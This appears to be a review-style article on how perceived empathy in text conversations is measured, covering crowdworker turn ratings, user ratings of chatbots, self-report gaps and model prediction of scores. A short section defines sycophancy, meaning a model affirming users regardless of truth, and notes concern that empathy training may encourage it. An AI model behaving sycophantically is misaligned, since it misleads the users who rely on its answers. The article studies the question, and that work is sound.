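# Perceived empathy in text conversation: how it is measured, and what happens when language models are trained to increase it

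## What is perceived empathy, and who can report it?

Perceived empathy is the empathy that someone other than the writer sees in the writer's words. The judge may be the person the writer was addressing or an outsider who reads the exchange later. Either way, the judgement rests on the text, whatever the writer felt. Researchers in counselling began measuring something close to this in the late 1950s, with questionnaires on how well clients felt their therapist understood them. Computer scientists later applied the idea to online support forums, customer service and chatbots. Developers now also train large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to write replies that people rate as more empathetic. Researchers disagree about whether this training makes the models less truthful or quicker to side with the user.

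Suppose a woman writes to a friend that her father died on Tuesday and that she had put off visiting him for a month. The friend replies, "I'm so sorry. You must keep going over that month." What the friend felt on reading the message, what the reply expresses, and what a reader perceives in it can all differ. The friend may have typed the reply with hardly a thought, or may have wept and then sent a reply that expressed less than they felt. The woman may read the second sentence as understanding or as an accusation.

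Barrett-Lennard (1981), in *The empathy cycle*, a paper on counselling, divided empathy into three phases. The listener resonates with what the other person is going through, then tries to convey that understanding, and the other person takes it in or doesn't. He saw room for considerable "slippage" between the phases and expected measures from different phases to be moderately associated at best. In *The Phases and Focus of Empathy*, Barrett-Lennard (1993) explained that slippage can happen when a therapist understands but keeps quiet because the client is in full flow, or speaks clearly but the client mishears. He thought a near-perfect match between the phases so unlikely that he would have doubted any data that showed one. *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2026) reports a gap between felt and expressed empathy in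 2,904 text conversations where participants comforted a language model that played a person in trouble. Participants reported feeling empathy, but much of it did not appear in their messages, at least according to another language model's scores.

### Kinds of felt empathy

*Empathy* (Cuff, Brown and colleagues, 2014) collects 43 definitions of the word, and perhaps the most discussed difference among them is whether empathy is understanding or emotion. Cognitive empathy is the ability to understand what another person feels, as when a friend works out that the daughter feels guilty. Affective empathy is an emotion that arises in the observer in response to the other person's, as when the friend's own mood drops. According to Cuff and colleagues, autistic people often appear to have difficulty with cognitive empathy but average levels of affective empathy, while psychopathic people show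 the opposite pattern.

*Distress and empathy* (1987), a review of psychological evidence, separates two emotional reactions to seeing someone in need. Personal distress is discomfort on one's own account, such as feeling alarmed, upset, worried or disturbed. Empathic concern is directed at the other person and includes feeling sympathetic, moved, compassionate or tender. The distinction matters because the two seem to motivate different behaviour. Distressed people try to relieve their own discomfort, which they may do as well by walking away as by helping, whereas people who feel concern seem to want to relieve the other person's need.

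Computer scientists still use data from a questionnaire based on these adjectives. *Empathy Detection from Text, Audiovisual, Audio or Physiological Signals* (Hasan, Hossain and colleagues, 2023), a review of 82 studies, describes a family of datasets in which people read a news story about someone coming to harm, write a short essay, and rate from 1 to 7 how strongly they feel each of six empathic emotions and eight distressed ones. The essay's empathy score is the average of the six empathic ratings. It measures how much empathy the writer reports feeling, and a reader of the essay might perceive much more or much less.

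### From the writer's feelings to the reader's judgement

That kind of score is hard to use for text, especially text from a machine. Concannon and Tomalin (2023), in *Measuring perceived empathy in dialogue systems*, distinguish inherent empathy, the capacity someone actually has, from perceived empathy. They argue that researchers can only estimate inherent empathy through someone's subjective judgement, even in humans. When they asked the chatbot BlenderBot3 whether it was empathetic, it answered that of course it was. Training can produce that answer whether or not the chatbot has any empathy, so they reserve "perceived" for judgements by a conversation partner or an observer and exclude self-report. Similarly, they note that some psychopaths have little affective empathy but come across as empathetic because they behave as if they had it.

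By measuring perception, a researcher can establish that one reply comes across as more empathetic than another without settling whether a chatbot feels anything. Chatbot users seem to make the same distinction. Cao, Laabadli and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes*, interviewed 21 people in the United States, most of whom believed that a chatbot cannot share their emotions or care about them as a person would. They still found chatbots empathetic, based on how well the replies reflected their situation and helped with it. The interviews cannot show how common this attitude is, because only people who had already perceived empathy from a chatbot could take part.

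Readers' beliefs about the writer still affect how much empathy they perceive. Concannon and Tomalin use the example of a chatbot that recommends chamomile tea to someone who cannot sleep. The chatbot can say "Some people say it can help" without drawing notice, but "It often helps me" reminds the user that the program neither drinks nor sleeps. Concannon and Tomalin expect such claims to lower perceived empathy.

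In text research, outside readers usually score both expressed and perceived empathy, so the two are easy to confuse. *A Computational Approach to Understanding Empathy Expressed in Text-Based Mental Health Support* (2020) defines expressed empathy as what a supporter communicates in writing, and divides it into emotional reactions, interpretations of the other person's feelings, and explorations of what that person has left unsaid. The paper acknowledges that people seeking support may perceive something different, but asking them for ratings at such a moment is difficult and ethically risky. Barrett-Lennard defined expression more strictly. For him, a listener who only mirrors the other person's words, with no inner response, has expressed no empathy. An annotator cannot check for an inner response from a transcript, and text research has in effect dropped that requirement.

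Xu and Jiang (2024), in *Multi-dimensional Evaluation of Empathetic Dialogue Responses*, measured expression and perception in the same messages. Raters read one message from each of about 2,000 customer-service conversations. They marked which of 16 communicative intents it contained, such as reassuring or explaining, and scored from 1 to 5 how engaged, understanding, sympathetic and helpful the speaker seemed. Messages that expressed sympathy scored higher on perceived sympathy than those that did not (3.48 and 3.04). Messages that simply answered a question scored about the same on sympathy as those that did not (3.08 and 3.07), but higher on engagement, understanding and helpfulness. Counting sympathetic phrases would miss this effect of answering questions. Xu and Jiang acknowledge as a limitation that the raters were outsiders guessing at a customer's experience, and that no customers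 reported their own.

### Vantage points and units

It matters who reports empathy, as well as what they report on. Hemmerdinger, Stoddart and Lilford (2007), in *A systematic review of tests of empathy in medicine*, sorted 36 tests for doctors and medical students by who fills them in. The doctor or student fills in 14 of the tests, an observer 17, and the patient only 5. Self-reports can concern a trait (a general disposition) or a state (what the person felt on one occasion). *Are You Really Empathic?* (2025) collects both from listeners, along with a separate score from the speakers they listened to.

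Both recipients and outsiders report perceived empathy. The daughter knows what she needed to hear, but any number of outsiders can judge the same reply, which lets a researcher see how much their judgements vary. Concannon and Tomalin chose outsiders for this reason when they adapted a therapist-rating scale for chatbots. Schmidmaier, Rupp and colleagues (2024) chose the user instead in *Perceived Empathy of Technology Scale (PETS)*. Their scale has ten statements, such as "The system understood my needs", and the user marks agreement with each on a slider. However, they tested the items with audio and video scenarios, so the evidence for the scale comes from people judging staged interactions rather than their own.

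The other choice is whether to rate a single turn, meaning one message by one speaker, or the whole conversation. "What was he like?" may seem inadequate as a lone message but exactly right after the daughter has begun to reminisce. A score for the whole conversation reflects how it developed but doesn't show which message helped.

| Who reports | On one turn | On the whole conversation | Measures |
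|---|---|---|---|
| First person (the writer) | The friend scores the feeling behind one reply | The friend fills in a questionnaire afterwards | Self-reported empathy |
| Recipient | The daughter scores one reply | The daughter scores the friend afterwards | Perceived empathy |
| Third party | An outsider scores one reply | An outsider scores the transcript | Perceived empathy |

Few datasets fill more than one or two of these cells. *Empathic Conversations* (2022) combines writers' self-reports, partners' ratings and turn-level scores. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) compares recipients' ratings with those of experts and crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks through an online marketplace).

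The usual way to compare two cells is the Pearson correlation, r, which runs from −1 to 1. It is high when people who score above average on one measure also score above average on the other, in proportion. It is near 0 when no straight-line relation links the two, and negative when high scores on one go with low scores on the other. The square of r is the share of the variation in one measure that a straight-line relation with the other accounts for. Hemmerdinger and colleagues point out that even an r of 0.84 leaves 29 per cent of the variation unaccounted for; an r of 0.3 leaves 91 per cent. Correlation also ignores the level of the scores. If the daughter always gives two points more than an outsider, r is 1 although they never agree, so studies of raters need agreement statistics as well.

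### Empathy for whom?

In the example so far, the person in trouble also receives the reply. Now suppose the two friends are discussing a newspaper report of a flood, and one writes, "Those poor children, I can't stop thinking about them." The message shows empathy for the children but none in particular for the friend. Hasan and colleagues call this parallel empathy, since both speakers direct their feeling at someone outside the conversation, and contrast it with a counsellor's one-way empathy for a client.

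Datasets differ in whom or what the empathy is directed at, though they all call their scores "empathy". In the peer-support data, the target is the person who asked for help. In the conversations about news stories that Hasan and colleagues describe, outsiders score each turn from 0 to 5, and in a later release the participants rate their partner's empathy towards the articles from 1 to 7. Someone in these conversations can score high even if their partner felt ignored, or score low despite listening attentively because they did not care much about the news story. Comparisons with scores from counselling datasets, or from chatbot conversations about the user's own troubles, have to account for this difference in target.

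Differences in what datasets label affect the models trained on them. In *The Muddy Waters of Modeling Empathy in Language*, Lahnala, Welch and colleagues (2025) took 18 labelling tasks from nine datasets, trained a model on one task, and tested whether that helped it with another. How finely a task defined empathy, and how directly its labels matched the definition, predicted the change in performance better than the amount of data or the similarity of the texts did. They did not rate the tasks by whom the empathy was for, so the experiment does not measure the effect of that mismatch.

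### Warmth, sympathy and politeness

Warmth is the degree to which a text leads readers to infer friendliness and good intent. "Lovely to hear from you, sending a big hug!" is a warm answer to the news of a death, but it shows no sign that the writer took the news in. A terse reply that names exactly what the daughter regrets could score low on warmth and high on perceived empathy. In practice the two overlap, partly because the instruments mix them. Concannon and Tomalin's chatbot scale, for example, includes warmth.

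Sympathy is harder to separate from empathy. Cuff and colleagues define empathy as "feeling as" another person does and sympathy as "feeling for" them, so an observer who responds to someone's sadness with concern, rather than becoming sad too, has sympathised. By that standard, the tender and compassionate feelings that *Distress and empathy* calls empathy are sympathy, and the essay scores derived from them measure sympathy. The scale by Schmidmaier and colleagues also includes the statement "The system sympathized with me". The distinction matters less for perceived empathy than it does in psychology, because an expression of sympathy can lead a reader to see empathy.

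Politeness means following expected conventions, and it can add surprisingly little to perceived empathy. In Xu and Jiang's data, messages containing an apology scored 3.12 on perceived sympathy, against 3.07 for the rest, and no higher on engagement, understanding or helpfulness. Customers hear many routine apologies, so the result may not apply to conversations about bereavement.

### Truth, agreement and training

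Whether a reply is true is separate from how it comes across. Accuracy is whether what a model says is true. If the daughter asks whether antibiotics would have cured her father's influenza and the model says yes, the answer is inaccurate, because influenza is a virus and antibiotics act on bacteria. Honesty is whether a model says what it takes to be true, judging by what it shows elsewhere. If the same model had explained the point correctly to a biology student, its answer to the daughter would also be dishonest. A model that gives everyone the same wrong answer is inaccurate but honest.

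Sycophancy is affirming what users believe or did, regardless of whether it is correct or right. Suppose the daughter barred her brother from the funeral because he came late to the hospital. A model is sycophantic if it tells her she was right and would have told her brother that *he* was right if he had written first, even though it may be correct about one of them. Cao and colleagues describe sycophancy as an empathic cue and define it as persistent agreement in order to maximise engagement. The first definition is easier to test because it covers only behaviour, not motive.

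Developers have three main ways of changing how a model replies. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model further to imitate example responses, such as condolence messages that readers rated highly. Preference optimisation uses pairs of responses, with one marked as better, and makes the model more likely to produce responses like the better one. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, each response is scored, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The score can come from a reward model, a second model that might predict how empathetic people would find a response. All three methods can use ratings of perceived empathy, but a developer who also wants the responses to be true has to account for truth when choosing the examples, marking the pairs or designing the score.

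## How do crowdworkers rate empathy turn by turn?

Training a model on perceived empathy takes many scored replies, which researchers often get by paying crowdworkers to score one message at a time. *Empathic Conversations* describes this procedure in unusual detail, and two competitions later reused its data.

### From a news story to a rated chat

The researchers chose 100 news articles about people coming to harm that had drawn the most empathy and distress from earlier readers. One was about a fuel tanker explosion that killed 73 people in Mozambique. On Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, 110 workers answered questions about their background and personality, read five articles each, and wrote down their reactions. The researchers checked the answers by hand and invited back the 92 workers who had done the task properly. Of these, 75 went on to chat.

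Before each chat, two workers read the same article. Each wrote an essay of 300 to 800 characters about it and filled in the questionnaire on empathic concern and personal distress. They then discussed the article by text for at least 15 turns, with instructions to express their empathy towards it. At the end, each rated from 1 to 7 whether the other person "had genuine empathy". Chats took half an hour on average, and each worker earned $1, plus a bonus of $1.50 for 15 to 20 turns or $2 for more.

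Five pairs discussed each article, which produced 500 conversations and 1,000 partner ratings. The average worker took part in 13 conversations, but one took part in 88, and one pair met 11 times without knowing it.

The researchers then posted the finished conversations as new tasks. In each task, a worker scored every turn of one conversation for a single aspect: empathy, self-disclosure (how much the speaker revealed about themselves), strength of emotion, or whether the emotion was positive or negative. In pilot runs, raters had agreed most when they scored each aspect separately. Three workers scored each turn, and they could see the turns before it (Barriere, Sedoc and colleagues, 2023, *Findings of WASSA 2023 Shared Task on Empathy, Emotion and Personality Detection*). Each task paid $0.25, plus $0.75 for good work. A typical conversation has about 22 messages, so a worker earned between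 one and five cents per score.

The raters came from the same pool as the speakers. Less than 3 per cent of the ratings are of the rater's own conversations, and anyone who uses the data can remove these. The raters' knowledge of the assignment is harder to correct for. They knew that the speakers had been told to express empathy, because they had received the same instructions, and they may have given credit for effort or discounted it. The pool was also small, so the thousands of scores reflect at most 75 people's ideas of what empathy is.

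### The question and the scale

The question about empathy had two parts. The worker first judged whether the speaker "is taking on the feelings of the suffering victim". If so, the worker rated how much the speaker seemed to put "him or herself into the shoes of the suffering victim". The scale ran from 1, for "not at all", to 5, for "extremely", and a score of 2 meant "a little bit". Workers could also answer NA if it was impossible to tell.

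The "victim" is the person in the news article, not the chat partner. The wording also combines two kinds of empathy. Taking on someone's feelings is affective empathy, while putting oneself in their shoes is closer to cognitive empathy. A worker who saw only one kind in a message had to decide how much it counted.

Some later papers describe a different scale. *Turn-Level Empathy Prediction Using Psychological Indicators* (Furniturewala and Jaidka, 2024) gives the range as 0 to 5 and includes a sample turn labeled 0.6667. Three ratings between 1 and 5 cannot average less than 1, so someone must have entered certain answers as 0. These were probably the NAs, or cases where a worker answered no to the first part of the question, but none of the papers explains the rule.

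The number of rated turns differs too. *Empathic Conversations* reports 5,821, but *Findings of WASSA 2024 Shared Task on Empathy and Personality Detection* (Giorgi, Sedoc and colleagues, 2024) reports 11,166 in what appear to be the same 500 conversations. The original paper may have counted pairs of messages, one from each person. Its appendix calls six alternating messages three turns, and doubling 5,821 gives 11,642, close to the later figure. However, the paper also mentions 1,400 turns in 54 conversations, about 26 per conversation, which looks like a count of single messages. If 5,821 also counts single messages, it may cover only those that had scores when the paper appeared. Either way, the conversations contain about 11,000 single messages.

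### Scoring a short exchange

Suppose two workers, Ana and Ben, have read about a flood that destroyed a school. Ana opens with "Did you read to the end?" Ben replies, "Yes. I keep picturing the parents waiting outside, not knowing." Ana mentions that her sister once lost her house in a flood, and Ben answers, "Oh no, you must have been so worried about her. Is she all right now?" Three raters might score the messages like this:

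| Message | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's opening question | 1 | 1 | NA | 1.00, or 0.67 if NA counts as 0 |
| Ben on the waiting parents | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4.33 |
| Ana on her sister's house | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.00 |
| Ben on Ana's worry | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2.00 |

The label is the average of the three ratings. The dataset does not seem to document this rule, but Furniturewala and Jaidka infer it from the fractional labels, which increase in steps of a third.

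Ben's last message is the kindest in the exchange, at least towards Ana. Two raters follow the question strictly and give it 1, because neither Ana nor her sister is the victim in the article. The third responds to the kindness and gives it 4. The averaged label, 2, means "a little bit", which none of them chose. Ana's message has the same label because all three of its raters gave it 2, so the averages used to train a model don't distinguish agreed scores from disputed ones.

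Ana's opening question, "What did you think about this article", shows why the treatment of NA matters. Its label in the real data is 0.6667, which fits two ratings of 1 and one NA entered as 0. If the NA had been left out, the label would have been 1. A model trained on these labels may learn to treat "impossible to tell" as less empathetic than "not at all".

### Three scores instead of one

EPITOME, the scheme from *A Computational Approach to Understanding Empathy Expressed in Text-Based Mental Health Support*, gives each reply three scores, one each for emotional reactions, interpretations and explorations. A component scores 0 if it is absent, 1 if it is weak and 2 if it is strong. The paper illustrates the levels with replies to someone who writes that they are about to have an anxiety attack:

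| Component | Weak (1) | Strong (2) |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional reaction | "Everything will be fine" | "I feel really sad for you" |
| Interpretation | "I understand how you feel" | "This must be terrifying" |
| Exploration | "What happened?" | "Are you feeling alone right now?" |

In each case the stronger reply names a feeling. Ben's "you must have been so worried about her" would therefore count as a strong interpretation, although it earns little or no credit on the question in *Empathic Conversations*. A reply that offers only advice, such as "Try talking to friends", scores 0 on all three components, even if it is helpful.

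The researchers judged short-term crowdwork unsuitable for such distinctions, so they hired eight freelancers through Upwork, trained each of them by phone for 30 minutes to an hour, and gave them feedback on 50 to 100 practice posts. The eight then scored 10,143 pairs of a post and a reply from Reddit and TalkLife, a peer-support network, and highlighted the words that justified each score. Only 461 of the 7,062 TalkLife replies, or about 7 per cent, contained a strong emotional reaction.

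A post and its reply give the rater less information than a conversation does. The rater can't see whether the two people had spoken before or what the person in distress wrote next.

### When users rate the turns themselves

In both datasets, outsiders score the turns, but in *SENSE-7*, Suh, Le and colleagues (2025) asked the chatbot's users to score them. For about four weeks, employees of a large technology company used an assigned chatbot whenever they wanted help with a task or with a personal or work problem. The researchers assigned the chatbots at random and did not tell participants which of four they had: GPT-4, GPT-4 with added instructions to be more empathetic, Llama 2, or a version of GPT-3.5 that kept track of what the user wanted.

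After each conversation, the participants went back over the chatbot's replies. They rated every reply from 1 (very poor) to 5 (very good) for empathy overall and on seven dimensions, or marked it as not applicable. The dimensions cover whether the chatbot

- understood the user's feelings,
- understood the user's point of view,
- responded appropriately, including in when it gave advice,
- showed concern and a wish to help,
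- showed curiosity,
- took the user's circumstances into account, and
- recalled and used earlier details.

Participants then rated the conversation as a whole on the same seven dimensions. The 109 people who completed the study produced 695 conversations with 6,997 rated replies. Suh and colleagues shared 672 of the conversations and withheld the other 23 because they were too sensitive or too difficult to anonymise.

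"Very good" on this scale describes how well the chatbot handled empathy, while "extremely" on the *Empathic Conversations* scale describes how much empathy there was. A user with a spreadsheet problem might want very little empathy and give a brisk reply the top rating. Participants considered empathy relevant to only 45.9 per cent of the replies.

When all seven dimensions applied to a reply, their ratings rose and fell almost together. Cronbach's alpha, which measures this consistency and has a maximum of 1, was 0.961. Perhaps users who liked a reply rated it highly on every dimension. Even so, 8.4 per cent of these replies were rated poor on one dimension and good on another, and a single score would hide those conflicts.

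Suh and colleagues counted a turn as poor if the user rated it 1 or 2 on any dimension. They also found that conversations with at least one poor turn scored 0.657 points lower overall on the five-point scale, after adjustment for the chatbot, the topic, and the user's traits and mood. The gap was large relative to the usual spread of ratings (a standardised difference of 1.142). Users who had a poor turn were also less likely to say that they had completed their task or would use the chatbot again.

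These ratings are weaker evidence than they seem that a single bad reply spoils everything before it. Users found empathy relevant to about five replies in an average conversation. If four of those earn a 4 and one earns a 1, averaging alone lowers the score from 4 to 3.4. Some of these conversations may also have had several poor replies. Users scored the individual replies just before they scored the whole conversation, so marking one as poor may have reminded them of it. A user who was annoyed for some other reason may also have marked down both. An experiment that inserted a poor reply into some conversations at random could separate these explanations.

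### How well can models predict the scores?

Once people have rated enough turns, researchers can train a model to predict the ratings of new turns. In *Empathic Conversations*, predictions from a recurrent neural network, an older type of language model, had a correlation of 0.575 with the human empathy ratings. The correlation rose to 0.613 when the network also received the human ratings of the same turn for emotion and self-disclosure. RoBERTa, a 2019 language model that the researchers trained further on the rated turns, reached 0.771.

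These figures may overstate the models' performance. The researchers split the turns at random into training and test sets, so messages from the same conversation could end up in both. A model could then do well partly by recognising the article or the speakers.

Competitions at WASSA, an annual workshop on analysing opinion and emotion in text, provided a harder test. The organisers gave teams the original conversations for training, then tested the teams' models on new ones. They also entered their own version of RoBERTa as a baseline.

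| Test | RoBERTa | Best other system |
|---|---|---|
| *Empathic Conversations*, random sample of turns | 0.771 | 0.613 |
| Barriere and colleagues, 50 new conversations | 0.660 | 0.708 |
| Giorgi and colleagues, 67 new conversations | 0.694 | 0.582 |

In 2023 the winning team used a much larger relative of RoBERTa. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.708 with the labels, which accounts for about half of the variation in them. One team designed its model to track how each speaker's state changes over a conversation, but it did worse than larger models that simply read some of the surrounding text. In 2024 none of the nine teams beat the baseline on empathy, even though some used newer models such as GPT-4o and Llama. The test conversations differed from year to year, so the fall in correlation from 0.708 to 0.582 does not show that the systems got worse.

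Furniturewala and Jaidka entered the 2024 competition, and their results support the suspicion about random splits. Their best model reached 0.68 on messages they had held back at random from the training data, but only 0.534 on the official test. They also had GPT-4o score messages without training it on the dataset, and it reached 0.38. That result is weak evidence about current models, which are far more capable, and GPT-4o had not learned how these particular workers used the scale.

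A message's wording helps predict the score outsiders will give it, but that score may not measure what the question asks about. Furniturewala and Jaidka had GPT-4o rate each message for several possible ingredients of empathy and compared the results with the human labels. The labels correlated at 0.481 with emotional language and 0.437 with sympathy, but only 0.186 with perspective-taking. Perspective-taking should matter more than this, since the question is about putting oneself in the victim's shoes. Workers may have scored emotional words instead, or GPT-4o may have been poor at spotting perspective-taking.

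A model that predicts outsiders' turn scores well may not predict the partner's rating well. In a separate contest at the 2024 competition, four teams tried to predict how the partner rated the speaker after the conversation. The best team reached a correlation of 0.193, which was not statistically significant. The test set was small, so a modest relation could have gone undetected. But turn scores correlate only weakly with partners' ratings, so even a model that reproduced the turn scores perfectly would miss most of what the partner perceived.

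High accuracy can also be misleading when most items share a label. EPITOME's model gave the right score for interpretations in 87.5 per cent of TalkLife replies, but a program that always answered "absent" would have been right about 78 per cent of the time. In SENSE-7, Suh and colleagues asked GPT-4o to predict each conversation's empathy level, which they calculated from the average of the user's turn ratings. GPT-4o came within one level 96 per cent of the time. Always guessing "good" would have achieved 97 per cent, because users rated nearly all the conversations neutral or better. GPT-4o's predictions did match the order of users' ratings somewhat, with a rank correlation of 0.369.

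Training a model on one scheme may not help it with another. In experiments by Lahnala and colleagues, which included both *Empathic Conversations* and EPITOME, training first on a different empathy task rarely improved the results significantly and often made them worse.

The risk is greatest when developers use a predicted empathy score as a target. *Detection != Reliable Control* (2026) describes attempts to steer language models along an internal direction associated with empathy. The automated empathy score could change without any demonstrated change in how much empathy people perceived. This doesn't rule out a small effect on people, but a developer who sees the score rise still needs to check with human readers.

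Human and automated scores can also conflict. In *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026), a study of chatbots that coach people to exercise, some participants rated the deliberately unempathetic chatbot as the most empathetic. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored the conversations on EPITOME's three components, rated it lower. The researchers conclude that non-expert users may struggle to distinguish levels of empathy. That conclusion makes sense if the aim is to measure how much empathy a text expresses, but a measure of perceived empathy should predict users' ratings, and the automated score failed to do so for these participants.

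### What rating by turn gains and loses

Turn scores let a researcher compare a message that worked with one that failed in the same conversation. They also provide far more data, since the 500 conversations yielded about 11,000 turn labels but only 1,000 partner ratings. Each task paid at most a dollar, so getting three empathy ratings for every turn would have cost no more than about $1,500 before fees.

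With that much data, researchers can train a model and apply it to collections too large for human raters. The EPITOME researchers ran theirs on 235,000 TalkLife interactions and concluded that most peer supporters do not become more empathetic with experience. However, 11,000 labels contain less information when some come from the same conversation, because those messages share the same speakers and topic.

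Outside raters mainly lack context. Raters in *Empathic Conversations* saw the earlier turns, but a message's effect is often clear only from the reply to it. One SENSE-7 participant told the chatbot about trouble making progress on several projects and received seven suggestions. The participant called this overwhelming, and the chatbot apologised and offered three more. An outsider might have credited the apology, but the participant rated the reply as poor and described its empathy as superficial. Another participant marked the chatbot down for not suggesting videos but had never asked for any, so an outsider could not have learned of that wish even from the full conversation.

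Raters can also score only the messages that were sent. Their turn-by-turn scores don't capture unwanted advice that the grieving daughter's friend held back, or the friend's failure to ask about her father, and each message may still look kind.

Averaging the ratings of individual turns also hides how empathy builds up. A conversation that starts coldly and ends warmly has the same average as one that goes the other way, although the daughter would probably feel very different at the end. Sometimes a reply works only because of something said much earlier. A SENSE-7 participant who was worried about their dog felt heard when the chatbot recalled that they had been cutting the dog's walks short. The same reply would have meant little if the participant had only just mentioned the walks.

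To keep the detail of turn scores while adding context, *Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue* (2026) uses an LLM judge (a language model that rates text in place of a person) to score each of a supporter's turns from 1 to 5, given the conversation so far. The judge scores helpful behaviours, such as validating emotions, separately from behaviours that undermine empathy. Examples that experts had scored 1, 3 and 5 show it how to use the scale.

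That still leaves omissions unscored. To score them, a rater has to consider the whole conversation, as crowdworkers did for *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*. Between 2 and 11 crowdworkers rated each of 50 conversations about problems at work. They scored from 1 to 5 how much the supporter did things such as asking open-ended questions or giving unsolicited advice. A supporter who never asks a question gets a 1 for asking open-ended questions, even if there is nothing wrong with any single message.

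## Do people's reports of their own empathy match what others perceive?

People's reports of their own empathy match other people's ratings weakly at best. The reasons matter to anyone who trains models on such data. The self-reports may be poor data because people fill in the questionnaires carelessly, or they may include feelings that people often leave out of their writing and that readers therefore couldn't have seen.

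### How people report their own empathy

Text researchers mostly measure empathy as a passing state with the Batson scale, the adjectives from *Distress and empathy*. In *Modeling Empathy and Distress in Reaction to News Stories*, Buechel, Buffone and colleagues (2018) presented the scale as a grid, with a row for each word and columns from 1 to 7. The six empathy words are warm, tender, sympathetic, softhearted, moved and compassionate.

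One participant, who wrote that it must be hard to see your parents split up even as an adult, scored 4.8 for empathy and 3.1 for distress. Another wrote about the murder of two women and scored 4.0 and 5.5. A third mocked a man who had smashed Donald Trump's star on the Hollywood Walk of Fame, and scored 1.0 and 1.3. The scores suit the essays, but the researchers chose these essays as illustrations.

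The most common questionnaire for measuring empathy as a lasting trait is the Interpersonal Reactivity Index (IRI), which the psychologist Mark Davis published in 1980. People rate how well each statement describes them. Some statements cover empathic concern, such as often having tender feelings for people less fortunate than oneself. Others cover perspective-taking, such as trying to understand friends by imagining how things look to them. The rest cover fantasy (getting caught up in the feelings of fictional characters) and personal distress (feeling anxious or helpless in emergencies).

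The workers in *Empathic Conversations* filled in the IRI when they signed up. Those with high scores for empathic concern or perspective-taking reported more empathy in response to the articles, and their chat partners rated them higher. Workers with high personal distress scores got lower ratings from their partners.

### Three views of the same conversations

The researchers who built that dataset compared self-reports, partners' ratings and outsiders' turn scores.

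| Comparison | Correlation | Variation accounted for |
|---|---|---|
| Opening speaker's self-reported empathy and partner's rating | 0.125 | 1.6% |
| Other speaker's self-reported empathy and partner's rating | 0.35 | 12% |
| Opening speaker's self-reported distress and partner's rating | 0.125 | 1.6% |
| Other speaker's self-reported distress and partner's rating | 0.262 | 7% |
| Outsiders' turn scores and partner's rating | 0.13 | 1.7% |
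| Outsiders' turn scores and self-reported empathy | not significant | – |

Oddly, self-reports matched others' perceptions better for the speaker who replied than for the one who opened. The researchers suggest that the opener was usually whoever finished the article and questionnaire first, and they found openers less empathetic on average. People who hurried may also have answered with less thought. The same 75 people kept returning, so the conversations were not independent. If they had been, chance would rarely produce such a gap with 500 speakers in each role.

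Partners' ratings also clustered near the top of the seven-point scale. With so little variation in the ratings, the correlations may understate how well people's feelings came across.

Partners' ratings correlated more strongly with speakers' pronoun use (0.468) than with anything the speakers had reported. The correlation with word count was only 0.074. The researchers noticed that workers who could relate an article to their own lives came across as more empathetic. Ana's remark about her sister's flooded house is an example, and such stories are hard to tell without "I", "my" and "she". The correlation with pronoun use doesn't show that adding pronouns to a message would make it seem more empathetic.

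### Misjudging how one comes across

People may not know how they come across. Sun and Vazire (2019), in *Do People Know What They're Like in the Moment?*, had 248 people wear an audio recorder for a week and describe their current personality four times a day. Observers then rated their personality from the recordings. The participants showed insight into how extraverted and conscientious they were being, and probably into their neuroticism. The evidence was weaker for agreeableness, the trait closest to kindness. In Live Science's *People Don't Know When They're Being Jerks*, Sun said that listeners should be able to hear whether someone is being kind or rude. If so, the participants, rather than the observers, probably misjudged.

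*Empathic Conversations* cites this study to explain its low correlations, but the study fits the paper's data less well than it seems to. Workers used the Batson scale to rate their feelings about an article before the chat began. They could not have misjudged their impression on their partner, because they had not yet made one.

### Feeling empathy without expressing it

Someone can also feel empathy and fail to put it into words. Kumar and colleagues tested this with 968 people in the United States, recruited online through Prolific. Each participant had three four-minute text conversations with a language model playing someone who had lost a job, missed a promotion, felt undervalued at work, learned that a parent had cancer, or lost a parent. Participants wrote 16,975 of the 33,938 messages.

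Before the first conversation, participants filled in two questionnaires on trait empathy. After each conversation, they rated their own performance. An LLM judge scored every conversation from 1 to 5 on three helpful behaviours (encouraging the other person to say more, validating emotions and showing understanding) and three unhelpful ones (giving unsolicited advice, turning the conversation to oneself and dismissing emotions). The overall score was the sum of the helpful ratings minus the sum of the unhelpful ones, and could range from −12 to 12.

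Trait empathy accounted for at most 0.4 per cent of the variation in that score. Participants' ratings of their own performance also matched the judge's ratings poorly. After the chats, 87 per cent said they had shown understanding "quite a bit" or "very much", but the judge rated only 9 per cent as having done so effectively. For encouraging the other person to say more, the figures were 74 and 18 per cent. The size of these gaps depends on how strict the judge was, but strictness would not explain why self-ratings accounted for only 2.7 per cent of the variation in encouragement and less than 0.1 per cent in showing understanding.

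The researchers also randomly assigned participants to four groups. One got no feedback. Another watched two instructional videos, each under a minute long. A third got personal feedback from an AI coach after the first and second conversations, and the fourth got both the videos and the personal feedback. The table compares the first conversation with the average of the later two. An improvement counts as reliable if it is larger than measurement error would explain.

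| Group | Average gain in overall score, in standard deviations | Participants who reliably improved |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | (comparison group) | 2.9% |
| Videos | 0.55 | 9.0% |
| AI coach | 0.98 | 21.6% |
| Both | 1.26 | 26.3% |

Coached participants gave less advice and asked more questions, without writing noticeably more. The average effects were large for such brief training, but even in the best group, about three-quarters of participants did not reliably improve.

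The coach taught the same six behaviours that the judge scored, and both ran on GPT-4o, so participants might have learned only how to raise the judge's scores. To test this, the researchers showed other people pairs of conversations and asked which would make someone in trouble feel more heard. These raters chose the higher-scoring conversation 73 per cent of the time when the scores differed by 5 points, and 93 per cent when they differed by 10. Coaching raised scores by only 2.9 points on average. Kumar and colleagues estimate that an observer would prefer the coached version about two-thirds of the time, but their fitted curve implies about 58 per cent, so people would probably notice only a modest improvement.

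The coaching results suggest that many people lack the technique rather than the feeling. Participants' messages improved within about 20 minutes, although the coach never tried to make them feel more empathy. Even some of the low-scoring messages may have come from real concern, since people often give advice because they want to help. However, the evidence about what participants felt is limited to the trait questionnaires and one statement after each chat, "I empathized with my conversational partner's experiences and feelings". The partner was a program playing a role.

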